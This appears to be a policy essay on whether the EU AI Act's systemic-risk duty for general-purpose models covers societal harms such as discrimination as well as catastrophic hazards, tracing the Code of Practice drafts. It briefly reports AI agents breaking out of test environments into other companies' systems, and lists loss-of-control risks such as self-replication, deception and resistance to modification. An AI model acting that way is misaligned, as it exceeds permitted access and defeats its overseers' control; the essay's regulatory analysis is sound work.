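# Should one systemic-risk duty for general-purpose AI models cover both societal harms and catastrophic hazards?

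## The duty and the two kinds of risk placed under it

The EU AI Act, enacted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models on which companies build many different products. The European Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for such models. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) reports that legislators added them during the negotiations because the models had drawn attention and posed risks that the rules on uses did not adequately cover. Companies that offer the most capable of these models must assess and mitigate "systemic risk", which the Act defines so broadly that help with building a weapon and discrimination against a minority may both qualify.

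### Which models and companies the duty binds

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a familiar example. The legal definition in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market, whether or not it charges for it. Customers who adapt another company's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

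The heavier duties apply only to providers of models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to that class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as the technology advances.

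At first only a handful of models passed the threshold. Experts appointed by the Commission have since written the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. The chairs of its safety chapter assumed that the duty would apply to 5 to 15 providers. Their statement opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of that chapter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it or look for measures other than computation. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026.

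Whether a model falls under the duty depends on its capabilities or, if the Commission designates it, on its impact, regardless of the kind of harm it might cause. A much weaker model that discriminated just as badly as a leading one would normally fall outside the duty.

### The four obligations and the meaning of systemic risk

The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55* contains four obligations. A provider must:

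- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the development of the model, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
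- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack.

The definition of "systemic risk" determines what a provider must assess and test for, so a wider definition means more testing and mitigation. The reporting obligation uses a different term, "serious incident", which Article 3 defines by its results. These include a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

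Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that contain it and then to the people who use them.

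The definition gives fundamental rights the same standing as public security, and in EU law those rights include protection from discrimination and respect for private life. But the words "specific to" could narrow what the definition covers. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to declare that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Under a strict reading like this, a bias that older models share might not be covered.

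Recitals, the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk in a single list, which starts with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health, followed by effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital then gives a longer list of risks, which it attributes to "international approaches". This includes deliberate misuse, failures of human control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy. Self-copying models appear directly before bias and discrimination, and the list does not mark any item as graver than another. The words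 "not limited to" leave it open to additions.

The Commission has kept to this breadth in its public statements. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission told providers of the most advanced models to address CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This is good evidence of how the supervisor understands the duty, but it does not settle how a court would interpret "specific to".

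### The Code of Practice and the AI Office's powers

Article 55 does not define an adequate assessment, and the Code is meant to fill that gap. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after a drafting process that involved more than 1,400 stakeholders by Gil Gasiola's count. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all general-purpose models, and only its Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. Companies that sign that chapter commit to identifying systemic risks (always four named ones, plus any others they find), analysing each and deciding whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they commit to mitigating it and repeating the process.

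Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with Article 55 either way. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) is published. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Under Article 55(2), regulators presume that a provider obeys the law if it complies with a harmonised standard, but not merely because it has signed the Code. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) was therefore wrong to write that signing brings a "presumption of conformity". This error does not affect CSET's other point, that signing should reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty.

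Most of the large developers have signed. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's company, which she calls X, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could not punish anyone for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,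 according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that officials prefer to start with technical dialogue with providers and use these powers when dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release, and another covered copyright and summaries of training data. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

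In early November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said her officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing at all. The answer is unclear because Article 3 excludes models still in research before release, while Article 55 includes risks that stem from development. Enforcement was still at an early stage in late November, when the open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully and to follow the Commission's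 questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

### Societal harms and catastrophic hazards

Most of the debate assumes that systemic risks fall into two families, although neither the Act nor Recital 110 groups them. A societal harm, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or damage to public debate, is spread over many people or institutions. A catastrophic hazard is something that could cause sudden mass harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyber-attacks or loss of control of a model.

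Recital 110 lists "harmful bias and discrimination" as a risk. An example would be a model that employers use to rank job applications and that places applicants lower when their writing shows traces of a minority dialect. The recital also lists the lowering of "barriers to entry" to weapons development, which would happen if a model gave a person without laboratory training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen.

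The harm falls differently in the two cases. Each applicant loses a little, perhaps one interview, and may never learn why, but the losses add up and fall on the same group every time. A released pathogen could kill a great many people within months, including people who have never used an AI product.

The two also differ in how often they happen. The ranking causes harm every working day for as long as employers use the model, while the pathogen may never exist, though even a single occurrence would be unacceptable.

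This difference in frequency affects what evidence is available before release. A tester can submit the same application in two dialects, compare the scores and repeat this ten thousand times before release, then check hiring records afterwards if employers will share them. There is no such series of cases for the pathogen. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, and must then judge how well success at the substitute predicts success at the real task. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks like this, where the available data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

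Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. Even a formula would settle little. Suppose, for illustration, that the biased ranking denies 100,000 people a fair hearing each year, and that the second model creates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an epidemic that makes a billion people gravely ill. Multiplying the chance by the number of victims gives an average of 100,000 victims a year for the epidemic too. But a lost interview is less serious than a grave illness, so somebody still has to weigh the two harms. An inspector would also find the ranking's 100,000 victims every year, but in almost every year would find nobody made ill by the pathogen.

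The line between the families is not sharp. Large-scale manipulation of voters, for one, could be a slow erosion or a sudden shock.

### Three senses of "one duty"

People who defend or attack a single duty do not always mean the same thing by "single". They may mean a single legal definition that covers both kinds of risk, so that the same supervisor can act on either. On its face, the Act has such a definition, although the dispute over "specific to" could change that.

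They may mean one procedure, in which a provider follows the same steps for the dialect case and the pathogen case and makes the same kind of decision about what is acceptable. The Code prescribes such steps for its signatories, but Article 55 does not.

Or they may mean one order of priority that decides which risks get staff, money and the regulator's attention when there is not enough for all of them. The Act sets no such order. The Code ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk, but this helps only after someone has compared risks as different as an unfair ranking and an epidemic. In practice officials do set priorities. In a non-binding remark to journalists in October 2026, Virkkunen said that the risks currently lay mainly in cybersecurity, with graver ones such as biological weapons possible in the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic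 wegen KI-Angriffen*.

A person can consistently accept one of these and reject another. A civil-rights lawyer may want the legal definition to include discrimination, so that the AI Office has power to act on it, but reject the shared procedure because laboratory tests of a model miss what happens in an employer's hiring system. A biosecurity specialist may accept both the definition and the procedure but insist that pathogens come first whenever time is short. A third person may prefer a separate statute on discrimination but want the same teams to test for both kinds of risk, since both kinds of testing need access to the same models.

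The two main objections to the present arrangement are mainly about priority. According to the dilution argument, adding societal harms to the duty weakens work on catastrophic hazards. According to the crowding-out argument, putting catastrophic hazards first pushes present societal harms aside. Both could be true at once if companies neglected one kind of risk and the regulator neglected the other. Both arguments assume that attention is scarce, which is reasonable for the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Neither argument by itself requires a narrower definition, because a regulator could instead reserve staff for each kind of risk and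 leave Article 3(65) as it is.

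## Whether societal harms meet the Act's definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Read loosely, this phrase covers most societal harms, but it excludes most of them if a risk must arise only in the most advanced models. Providers would then not have to assess discrimination, for example, because older, weaker models discriminate too.

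### Three readings of "specific to"

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read the phrase.

The strictest reading, which can be called the category reading, counts a risk as systemic only if that kind of risk first appears in the most advanced models. This excludes too much. Older models can already give some help to hackers, propagandists and bioterrorists, so even the hazards the legislators plainly had in mind would fail the test.

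On the level reading, a systemic risk can be of an old kind, but its level must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. "Level" here means the probability of harm combined with its severity, as in the Act's general definition of risk. A risk that is roughly equal in both groups of models does not count, even if it is very high.

Under the presence reading, the most advanced models need only have the capability that creates the risk, even if weaker models have it too. The ability to write text would be enough, so large-scale discrimination and false statements would easily qualify.

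Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open text but conclude that the level reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk, since probability and severity both come in degrees, and it fits Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with model capabilities. The presence reading fits poorly with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and the computation used in training. These measures identify unusually strong models, so they would be odd tests for a skill that every chatbot has.

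The Code gives this conclusion some support. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the safety chapter, the drafters ask signatories to resolve doubts about its list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm. They also say that a systemic risk typically "increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier". The "or" leaves room for risks that predate frontier models. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so these passages are evidence only of how the drafters understood the law.

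Some academic work does not apply the condition. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) quote the Act's definition but then treat systemic risk as large-scale societal risk. They drew 13 categories of risk from 86 papers, and discrimination is one of them. Their review describes how scholars use the term and was not meant to test which harms meet the legal definition.

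### What the Commission's guidelines add

Hacker and colleagues also rely on paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In their view, the Commission assumes there that high-impact capabilities exclude generic skills such as producing text.

A provider whose model crosses the computation threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. In these paragraphs, the Commission explains only what evidence to send, such as the model's benchmark results, architecture and number of parameters. It does not sort skills into generic and advanced ones or discuss which risks count. The inference is still sound, because if producing text were a high-impact capability, every language model would have one, and the procedure would be useless to the companies most likely to need it.

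Paragraph 5 more directly describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This replaces the Act's "capabilities" with "models", which makes the presence reading very hard to defend. However, the line is in an introduction, and the Commission quotes the full definition later. A separate Commission Q&A describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", so the Commission has not always limited systemic risks to the most advanced models.

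Paragraph 38 also affects how the level reading would work in practice. There the Commission writes that high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level and will change as models improve. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" because a model can lose its classification when stronger ones appear, even though its risks and uses have not changed.

In paragraph 40, the Commission rejects the argument that a model presents no systemic risk because its provider has put safeguards in place. Such a model still poses the risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages them. The paragraph concerns the classification of models, but if the Commission took the same approach to individual risks, a provider could not leave discrimination out of its assessment by arguing that training had suppressed it.

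The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Four harms under the three readings

The readings give different results for different harms.

| Harm | Category reading: is the kind of risk new? | Level reading: is the risk significantly higher? | Presence reading: do advanced models have the capability? |
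|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | No | Yes, if advanced models help much more | Yes |
| Large-scale discrimination | No | Disputed | Yes |
| False statements | No | Probably not, unless persuasiveness or reach counts | Yes |
| Sexualised fake images from older models | No | No | Yes, if the advanced model makes images |

Hacker and colleagues explain the level reading with the example of weapons. Both old and new models may give an attacker some help, but if the newest give significantly more, the risk is specific to them. Even here, the comparison needs a baseline, and the definition doesn't supply one. Suppose last year's leading model already gave a novice most of the help he needed, and this year's gives him slightly more. The risk has jumped compared with a model from three years ago but has barely changed since last year. It would be absurd for the duty to lapse because of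 that, so the baseline has to be some way behind the frontier. But an older baseline also makes it easier for other risks to qualify if they have grown over the same period.

False statements, which researchers call hallucinations, show the opposite trend. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found a hallucination rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, both now old models. Another found rates of 17 and 33 percent in two commercial research tools built for lawyers. The problem persists, but larger and newer models generally make fewer errors, so the risk measured by error rate is lower for the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to including it, which is that an advanced model may present a falsehood more convincingly, with sources that look correct, and people may then be more likely to act on it. This is plausible but would need its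 own evidence, because fewer errors lower the risk while more persuasive errors raise it.

The fake images are the hardest case for the Act. Hacker and colleagues point to "nudification", the use of image models well behind the frontier to produce fake nude pictures of real people. The harm is severe, but it does not count as a systemic risk under the level reading because a weak model can cause it. The presence reading would oblige the provider of an advanced image-making model to assess the risk, but the provider of the weaker model would still have no duty under Article 55 unless the Commission designated that model. Legislators have since dealt with part of the problem through amendments to the Act. Help Net Security reports that, from 2 December 2026, these ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material.

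### Whether bias grows as models advance

The evidence matters most for discrimination. Researchers have measured different things they call bias, and the results depend on which one they measure. Explicit bias appears when a tester asks a model directly about a group, while implicit bias appears without a direct question. For example, a model may never mention race but still rate people lower when they write in a dialect associated with a particular race.

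The result that best supports covering discrimination comes from Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models can be more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understand it better. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, cites this research in its critique of the draft Code, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Prejudice rose along with capability, which is the link that the level reading requires. However, the research predates today's leading models by several generations, and size is only one way an advanced model differs from a weak one.

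The other studies that Hacker and colleagues review give mixed evidence on how bias relates to model size. Bender and colleagues suggested in 2021 that larger training sets bring in more of society's prejudices. Research at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023 found that larger models can show less of certain explicit biases after training on feedback from people or from other models. Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared many models and found that bias depended heavily on the model and the context, and that larger models were not necessarily fairer. A 2024 study of more than 50 models found that implicit bias seemed to rise with size in two families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. In 2025 Bai and colleagues reported that models without explicit bias still form biased associations.

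As a rough pattern, feedback training can reduce the bias that testers ask about directly, while indirect bias persists or even grows. If this holds, a provider that tests only with direct questions will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its new model is fairer than the old one.

That does not yet show that advanced models are significantly more biased per decision, leaving aside how many decisions a model makes. Hacker and colleagues themselves call the findings mixed, and the studies date from 2021 to 2025, so they cannot show how the models on sale in late 2026 compare with their predecessors.

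The authors nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, although their abstract places it among the harms that fall outside current definitions. They base this conclusion on the argument that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so subtle biases do more damage.

Whether a newer model poses a "higher" risk can depend on whether the number of uses is part of the level of risk. In a hypothetical example, an older model ranks 100,000 job applications a year and wrongly marks down 4 percent of them, or 4,000. A newer model wrongly marks down only 2 percent, but employers use it for a million applications a year, so it wrongly marks down 20,000. The risk to each applicant has halved, but the total harm has grown fivefold.

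If wide use is enough to make discrimination a systemic risk, the authors should have treated false statements the same way. A model that errs less often but answers ten times as many questions can spread more falsehoods in total, yet the authors do not count wider use as a reason to include false statements. A consistent approach would either include both harms because the models are widely used or judge both on evidence about the models themselves.

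### CDT Europe's case for reach

CDT wants a model's reach to count explicitly toward systemic risk. It argues that the Code's drafters turned one test into two by requiring first that a model qualify as advanced, and then that each risk be traceable to what makes the model advanced. CDT considers the first test largely sufficient, because a model that crosses the threshold is likely to be the base for many products and will amplify old risks as well as create new ones. It cites Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with reach as well as capability, and Recital 111, which calls for thresholds that are strong predictors of a model's capabilities and "associated systemic risk".

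CDT's position conflicts with the Act's text on one point. Article 3(65) does mention reach, but as one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the market. The article separately requires that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot remove a condition from the article it explains. Recital 111 concerns the choice of models, not the choice of risks.

A better argument for counting reach is that the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because its impact, rather than its capabilities, is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. Suppose it designated a model of modest ability that half of Europe's employers used. If only risks specific to high-impact capabilities counted, the provider might have no systemic risks to assess, and the designation would achieve nothing. EU courts generally avoid readings that leave a provision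 without effect, which suggests that reach must count at least for designated models. A court could still apply a stricter test to other models in the class.

CDT also cites Article 3(49), which counts breaches of fundamental-rights law among the serious incidents that providers must report. Article 41(1), which it cites too, lets the Commission write its own rules in place of technical standards, including those for general-purpose models, if the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT finds it "perplexing" that neglecting these rights could disqualify a standard but not the Code.

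The point about incidents is the weaker of the two, since a duty to report harm after it happens does not imply a duty to predict it. Article 41(1) is harder to answer, because a standard for assessing systemic risk could hardly fall short on fundamental rights if rights had no place in that assessment. But the article would also make sense if only some risks to rights qualified, namely those that the most advanced models make significantly worse. These provisions therefore show that the duty covers some risks to rights, but not that it covers every large-scale breach of them.

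Other critics agreed with CDT but gave less legal detail. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) links the way companies pre-train, set up and fine-tune their models to risks to fundamental rights. This surely explains where bias comes from, but companies train their weaker models in much the same way, so it does not make the risk specific to the strongest models. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), people who had negotiated the Act wrote that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks which providers must assess. Their letter is good evidence of what they meant to achieve, but a court would begin with the text they adopted.

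### The chairs' view that specificity to the frontier is the core

The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter took the opposite position in their July 2025 statement accompanying the final text. They said the "core component" of the definition is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models.

They used this point mainly to argue that few companies should fall under the duty, which does not by itself limit the kinds of harm those companies must study. But the chairs wanted to limit the harms too, so they asked the Commission to confine the obligations to risks specific to the frontier. Their request suggests that the Act had not clearly done so already.

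The chairs' position is closer to that of Hacker and colleagues than it looks. A risk that rises sharply in frontier models can be specific to them even if weaker models carry some of it, so the chairs could accept the level reading. Their disagreement with Hacker and colleagues about discrimination could then be only about the evidence. The category reading would make the chairs' position untenable, because it would exclude the weapons and cyber risks that their own chapter emphasizes most.

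The chapter they drafted does not rule discrimination out either. An appendix names non-discrimination and privacy among the interests at risk, and lists "discriminatory bias" and a tendency to "hallucinate" as potential sources of systemic risk. A source is something that may give rise to a risk, and the risk must still meet all the conditions of Article 3(65), which the appendix repeats. Hacker and colleagues therefore go too far when they take these entries as support for treating bias and hallucination as systemic risks. The entries do show that the drafters expected providers to examine both.

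The Commission's August 2026 announcement included threats to fundamental rights. This is compatible with the level reading, but not with a version of the chairs' view that excludes rights from the start.

### The condition of impact on the Union market

A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues consider a narrow reading, in which only economic effects count, but favour a broader one, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that constitutes the market. One of their reasons is that Article 3(65) itself refers to market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights.

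The choice of reading matters little for discrimination, because its effects are economic. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly keeps employers from the best candidates, and one that scores borrowers unfairly cuts people off from credit. The narrow reading would matter more for harms such as false statements that damage a person's reputation or the quality of public debate, because a measurable effect on trade may be hard to find. The authors want the legislators to delete the condition.

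### What the law settles and what it leaves to choice

The Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, so a provider would have a weak case for refusing to consider them. On the level reading, it could reasonably argue that discrimination falls outside the duty if its new model showed no significant increase in discrimination over older ones. To make that argument, it would first have to compare the models using tests good enough to detect implicit bias.

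The Act does not specify which older models to compare with, how large an increase is significant, or whether wider use counts as greater risk. Until the Court of Justice rules, providers make these policy decisions first, and the AI Office can challenge them. Early clarification looks unlikely. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex, the Commission made a review of the computation threshold a priority for the year and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk.

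Hacker and colleagues propose that legislators define systemic risk by the harm alone, whatever model causes it, and state separately which models Article 55 covers. Coverage could depend on a minimum amount of training computation, a benchmark score, a release date or the size of the company. Legislators could adopt such limits to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement where it is most useful, without claiming that weaker models cannot do large-scale harm. Under this definition, large-scale discrimination would clearly be a systemic risk, and the remaining argument would be about which companies have to assess it.

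## How the drafters of the Code sorted the risks, and who objected

The Act does not settle whether discrimination is a systemic risk, but companies that wanted to comply needed a list of such risks. Under Article 56, the Code should identify the type and nature of systemic risks, so its drafters wrote the list. They listed discrimination as a mandatory risk in the first two drafts but removed that status in the third. Under the final text, a company must examine discrimination but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk.

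The drafters were independent experts whom the AI Office chose as chairs and vice-chairs. Matthias Samwald led the working group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake led the one on governance. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist well known for warning about catastrophic AI risks, led the group on technical safeguards. The drafters held separate workshops for companies that build the models, met with member states and the European Parliament, and received 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

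| Text | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Large-scale discrimination | Privacy, public health and other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination | Mandatory | Signatories may add them |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory | Signatories commit to considering them |
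| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | Listed for "potential consideration" | Listed for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; manipulation | Signatories must examine it, then decide | Signatories must examine them, then decide |

### Two drafts with discrimination on the mandatory list

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has very short entries for the six mandatory risks. The discrimination entry is a single line about large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The manipulation entry is far broader than its later versions, covering disinformation, election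 interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

Everything else was voluntary. Signatories could identify further risks, and the drafters suggested some, including major accidents, mass surveillance, and damage to public health, critical infrastructure or the environment. They had not decided how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, so they asked readers. They also asked which criteria make a risk systemic, a question they had not settled before publishing their list.

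The first draft had eight dimensions for describing a risk instead of a test. They included whether the risk was sudden or gradual, open or hidden, deliberate or accidental, and whether it combined high probability with low impact or the reverse. These dimensions did not favour catastrophic hazards, and an unfair ranking of job applicants and an engineered pathogen would have differed only in their descriptions.

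The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, 2025). The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reduced the mandatory risks from six to five, but only by folding automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". It kept discrimination, with a longer and more careful entry that covered discrimination resulting from a model's own propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. Its two examples were the wide use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from one model to the many products that companies build on it.

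The entry excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. It would have covered a model that marks down applicants for traces of a minority dialect, but if an employer ordered a fair model to reject those applicants, the model's provider would not have fallen under the entry, since the fault would lie with the employer.

The second draft gives discrimination its own entry among the five mandatory risks, although some later accounts wrongly say it made discrimination optional. The mistake is easy to make because the drafters placed a list of "additional risks for consideration" below those five, with fundamental rights as one heading. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so a reader who skims the headings will assume it belongs there. But the examples under that heading are privacy, surveillance and harmful content such as abuse images.

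The November draft already separated mandatory risks from other risks. The second draft slightly strengthened the treatment of those other risks. Signatories had been free to ignore them, and now they would commit to considering them.

More consequentially, the drafters answered their own question about criteria in December. Besides the conditions in the Act's definition, they named four features that point to a systemic risk: the harm arrives fast, it cascades, it is hard to reverse, and a few people or events can cause a great deal of it. The pathogen has all four, while the unfair ranking has perhaps one or two. A run of rejections can cascade through a person's working life and be difficult to undo, but the harm builds up slowly across thousands of employers, and no small group causes it.

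By these features alone, discrimination does not seem to belong on the list. It probably stayed because the second draft also used practical criteria. The drafters asked whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model's provider can meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone has shown in practice that parts of it can be assessed. Discrimination does well on all three. Researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years, while tests for loss of control were still new.

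The AI Office added a note to this draft warning that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including companies that do not sign the Code, and suggesting that the list might fit better in official guidelines. This was a reasonable worry, because it is odd for a voluntary document to set the scope of a binding duty. The list still stayed in the Code.

Putting a risk on the mandatory list did not satisfy every critic. *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, from the Italian legal publisher Filodiritto, gave the example of election interference. The second draft put it on the mandatory list, but the company itself would still judge whether its model's potential for manipulation was serious enough to count. The analysis considered it risky to handle so important a question through a code of practice at all. This objection applies to every version of the Code, and the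 later dispute over which risks belonged on the list did not answer it.

### The third draft cuts the list to four

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, according to *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), only cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control remain mandatory. The draft moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", together with privacy, freedom of expression, abuse images, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. Within a week, CDT objected that the main list no longer included any of the risks of bias, discrimination and loss of privacy that Recital 110 describes.

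Critics called the appendix optional, which is roughly right, but the drafters had been inconsistent. In the operative measure, they wrote that signatories "shall" select other systemic risks for assessment if the company could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. On paper, this duty was firmer than the December commitment to "consider" such risks. But the appendix's heading refers to potential consideration, and in a note on their changes the drafters described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A company that wanted to do nothing about discrimination could have cited the heading and the note in its defence.

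Discrimination lost the presumption that it is a systemic risk. The Code treats mandatory risks as systemic, so nobody has to show that they fit the Act's definition. For any other risk, the company must first apply that definition to its own model, including the disputed condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that had to assess discrimination under the December draft, whatever it thought of the law, could have argued under the March draft that older models discriminate too and stopped there. The drafters did expect companies to document which risks they had selected, so the AI Office could at least have challenged a thin explanation.

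Abuse images and non-consensual intimate images were never on a mandatory list, although rights groups later described them as downgraded alongside discrimination. The first draft treated them as an open question. The second, in December, listed them as a risk to consider, and the third, in March, weakened this to a risk for potential consideration. That change was much smaller than the one for discrimination, which went in a single draft from a risk that would certainly be assessed to one that might not be.

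The drafters also changed the entry on manipulation. In December its examples were large-scale election interference and campaigns that distort public discourse. In March the entry described the targeted distortion of a person's behaviour, especially over a long exchange with a model. Its examples were now large-scale fraud, the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. These characteristics include race and religion, so the mandatory list still addressed discrimination to a small extent. The entry would cover a model that exploits members of a minority, but not one that merely ranks them lower.

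Meanwhile, the remaining hazards became more detailed with each draft. The entry on cyber offence started as a phrase about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and by March it covered automated discovery, the writing of attack code, its operational use and attacks at scale. Loss of control grew from one line into a paragraph on self-replication, deception, resistance to modification and failures of oversight. Some of this detail was needed because these hazards were mandatory and companies have to know what to test for. But a company reading the third draft would have learned a lot about how to investigate loss of control and almost nothing about how to investigate discrimination.

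### Why the drafters shortened the list

In their note on the new list, the drafters said they had focused it more closely on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act dealt with them better. The note also shows that they had restored the name "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer. It doesn't mention any stakeholder who had asked them to remove discrimination.

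The chairs gave further reasons in an explainer that accompanied the draft. Critics answered in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Commissioner Virkkunen signed by sixteen organisations and individuals, including CDT Europe, the children's-rights group 5Rights Foundation, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

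#### Fit with companies' existing safety frameworks

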